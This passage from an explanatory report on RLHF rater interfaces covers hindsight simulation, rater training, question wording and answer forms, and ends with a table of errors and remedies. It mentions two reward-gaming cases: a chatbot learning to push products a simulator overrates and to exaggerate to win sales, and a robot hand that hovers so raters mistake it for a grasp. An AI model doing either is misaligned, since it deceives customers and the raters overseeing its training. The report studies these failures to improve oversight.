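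Simulation errors can still do harm. If the simulator wrongly records one television as having 8K, the chatbot gets credit whenever it sells that television to someone who wants 8K. It could then learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates, and even to exaggerate to make those sales. The protection also disappears if the simulator uses the conversation as input and treats the chatbot's claims as true.

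Hindsight also has to extend far enough. The researchers prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the apparent difference in value between two policies is within a fixed distance of the true difference:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

R is the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest error is 9 when the rater sees no consequences, 1.1 when the rater sees 20 steps of them, and 0.05 when the rater sees 50. Revealing a silent defect that only causes trouble after a year would take a long simulation, and the simulator would have to model the defect.

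Raters who see an outcome may also judge the luck instead of the advice. A good recommendation with a 90% chance of working will look bad one time in ten, and a reckless one will sometimes look good. These errors should average out over many simulated outcomes if the simulator's probabilities are accurate.

### Training raters and changing the form of the answer

Raters can also apply a different standard from the one the learning system assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that training people to judge clips by total reward or by regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones) moved their choices towards the intended standard. Participants practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs of clips.

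The training effect carried over only partly to a new task. The researchers trained people on the delivery van task, then had them judge clips from a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in total reward still shifted their choices significantly, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, which suggests that the calculation tired them. Training in regret also had less room to change choices, since untrained raters already tended to judge by regret.

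A better fit to the formula didn't always produce a better agent either. On the original task, training people to judge total reward made their choices more predictable, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in what total reward can reveal, not to the raters.

Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In one version of the delivery task, the van could enter a tunnel that took it to a random place. A foolish gamble on the tunnel that lands the van beside its goal is a bad decision with a good outcome. The researchers tried to make people judge outcomes by asking, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The wording instead moved people significantly towards judging decisions, and had no significant effect on how well their choices fitted the outcome standard. Each group had ten people,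 so the exact wording matters less than the general lesson that developers should test an instruction before relying on it.

All of these participants had learned the true rewards and could see everything the vehicle did. The experiments therefore test whether raters follow a formula, and provide little evidence about misperception. A rater who had learned to rate by regret would still have mistaken the hovering robot hand for a good grasp.

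The form of the answer matters too. Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six ways of recording an opinion in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026). They wrote it in 2022 but published it in October 2026, with a note on its relevance to RLHF. The 360 participants judged either summaries of news articles or colour adjustments to photographs, while software used their answers to propose new versions. Depending on the group, people scored one item at a time, chose between two, scored several together or ranked several using one of three designs. Two of the ranking designs allowed ties, and one of those also let people show how far apart the items were.

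Longer lists took more time per round than pairs, but no more time per item. People who scored one item at a time went through more rounds than those who compared two or scored several together. People ranking summaries chose "I don't know" about six times as often when ties weren't allowed as when they were. A person who finds two summaries equally good has a clear opinion, but a form without ties turns it into missing data. If the form also lacks an "I don't know" option, the rater has to pick one summary, and the developer records a preference that the rater doesn't have.

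Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking design with ties and distances, partly because it had the highest value in the software's estimates. But for the summaries, they found no significant advantage over the other two ranking designs (p = 0.78 and p = 0.39). The software inferred the values from participants' answers, using different optimisation methods for different interfaces. There was no correct answer to compare the values with, so the experiment can show which interface people use more easily but not which one records more accurate opinions.

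### Which change addresses which error

The table pairs each source of error with the change researchers have tried against it. The last column includes risks that follow from a design but that nobody has yet measured.

| Source of error | Change to the interface | Strength of the evidence | New error it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters skip or forget parts of long answers | Split answers into linked claims | Moderate for agreement with earlier raters (160 people), none for truth | Raters overlook whatever the software rewrites or fades |
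| Raters give vague overall scores to images with local faults | Mark faulty areas with a brush or points | Good for agreement (six raters), none for missed faults | Small or missing parts count for too little |
| Raters mentally correct misspelt text in images | Judge each word and gap | Good for agreement (six raters), accuracy untested | Raters may lose sight of the image as a whole |
| Raters don't know what something should look like | Show reference images | Good for reducing "unsure" answers, weak for agreement | A wrong reference misleads everyone |
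| A sensible plan hides mistakes in an agent's work | List requirements and assumptions | Weak (two studies of 12 people), with no more wrong answers caught in the controlled one | Raters become more confident in answers that are wrong |
| Raters can't find the fault without help | Show an AI system's evidence or critique | Mixed, and very thin for full critiques | Raters adopt the AI's mistakes, all in the same direction |
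| Raters mispredict the consequences | Show simulated consequences first | Good for the resulting chatbot (200 people), untested with human training ratings | Raters reward luck or the simulator's mistakes |
| Raters apply a different standard from the learning system | Train raters or reword the question | Moderate on the same task, weak on new ones (9 or 10 people per group) | Fatigue, or a shift towards an unintended standard |
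| The form forces a choice between equals | Allow ties and "I don't know" | Good for how people answer (360 people), none for accuracy | Raters may use ties to avoid hard comparisons |
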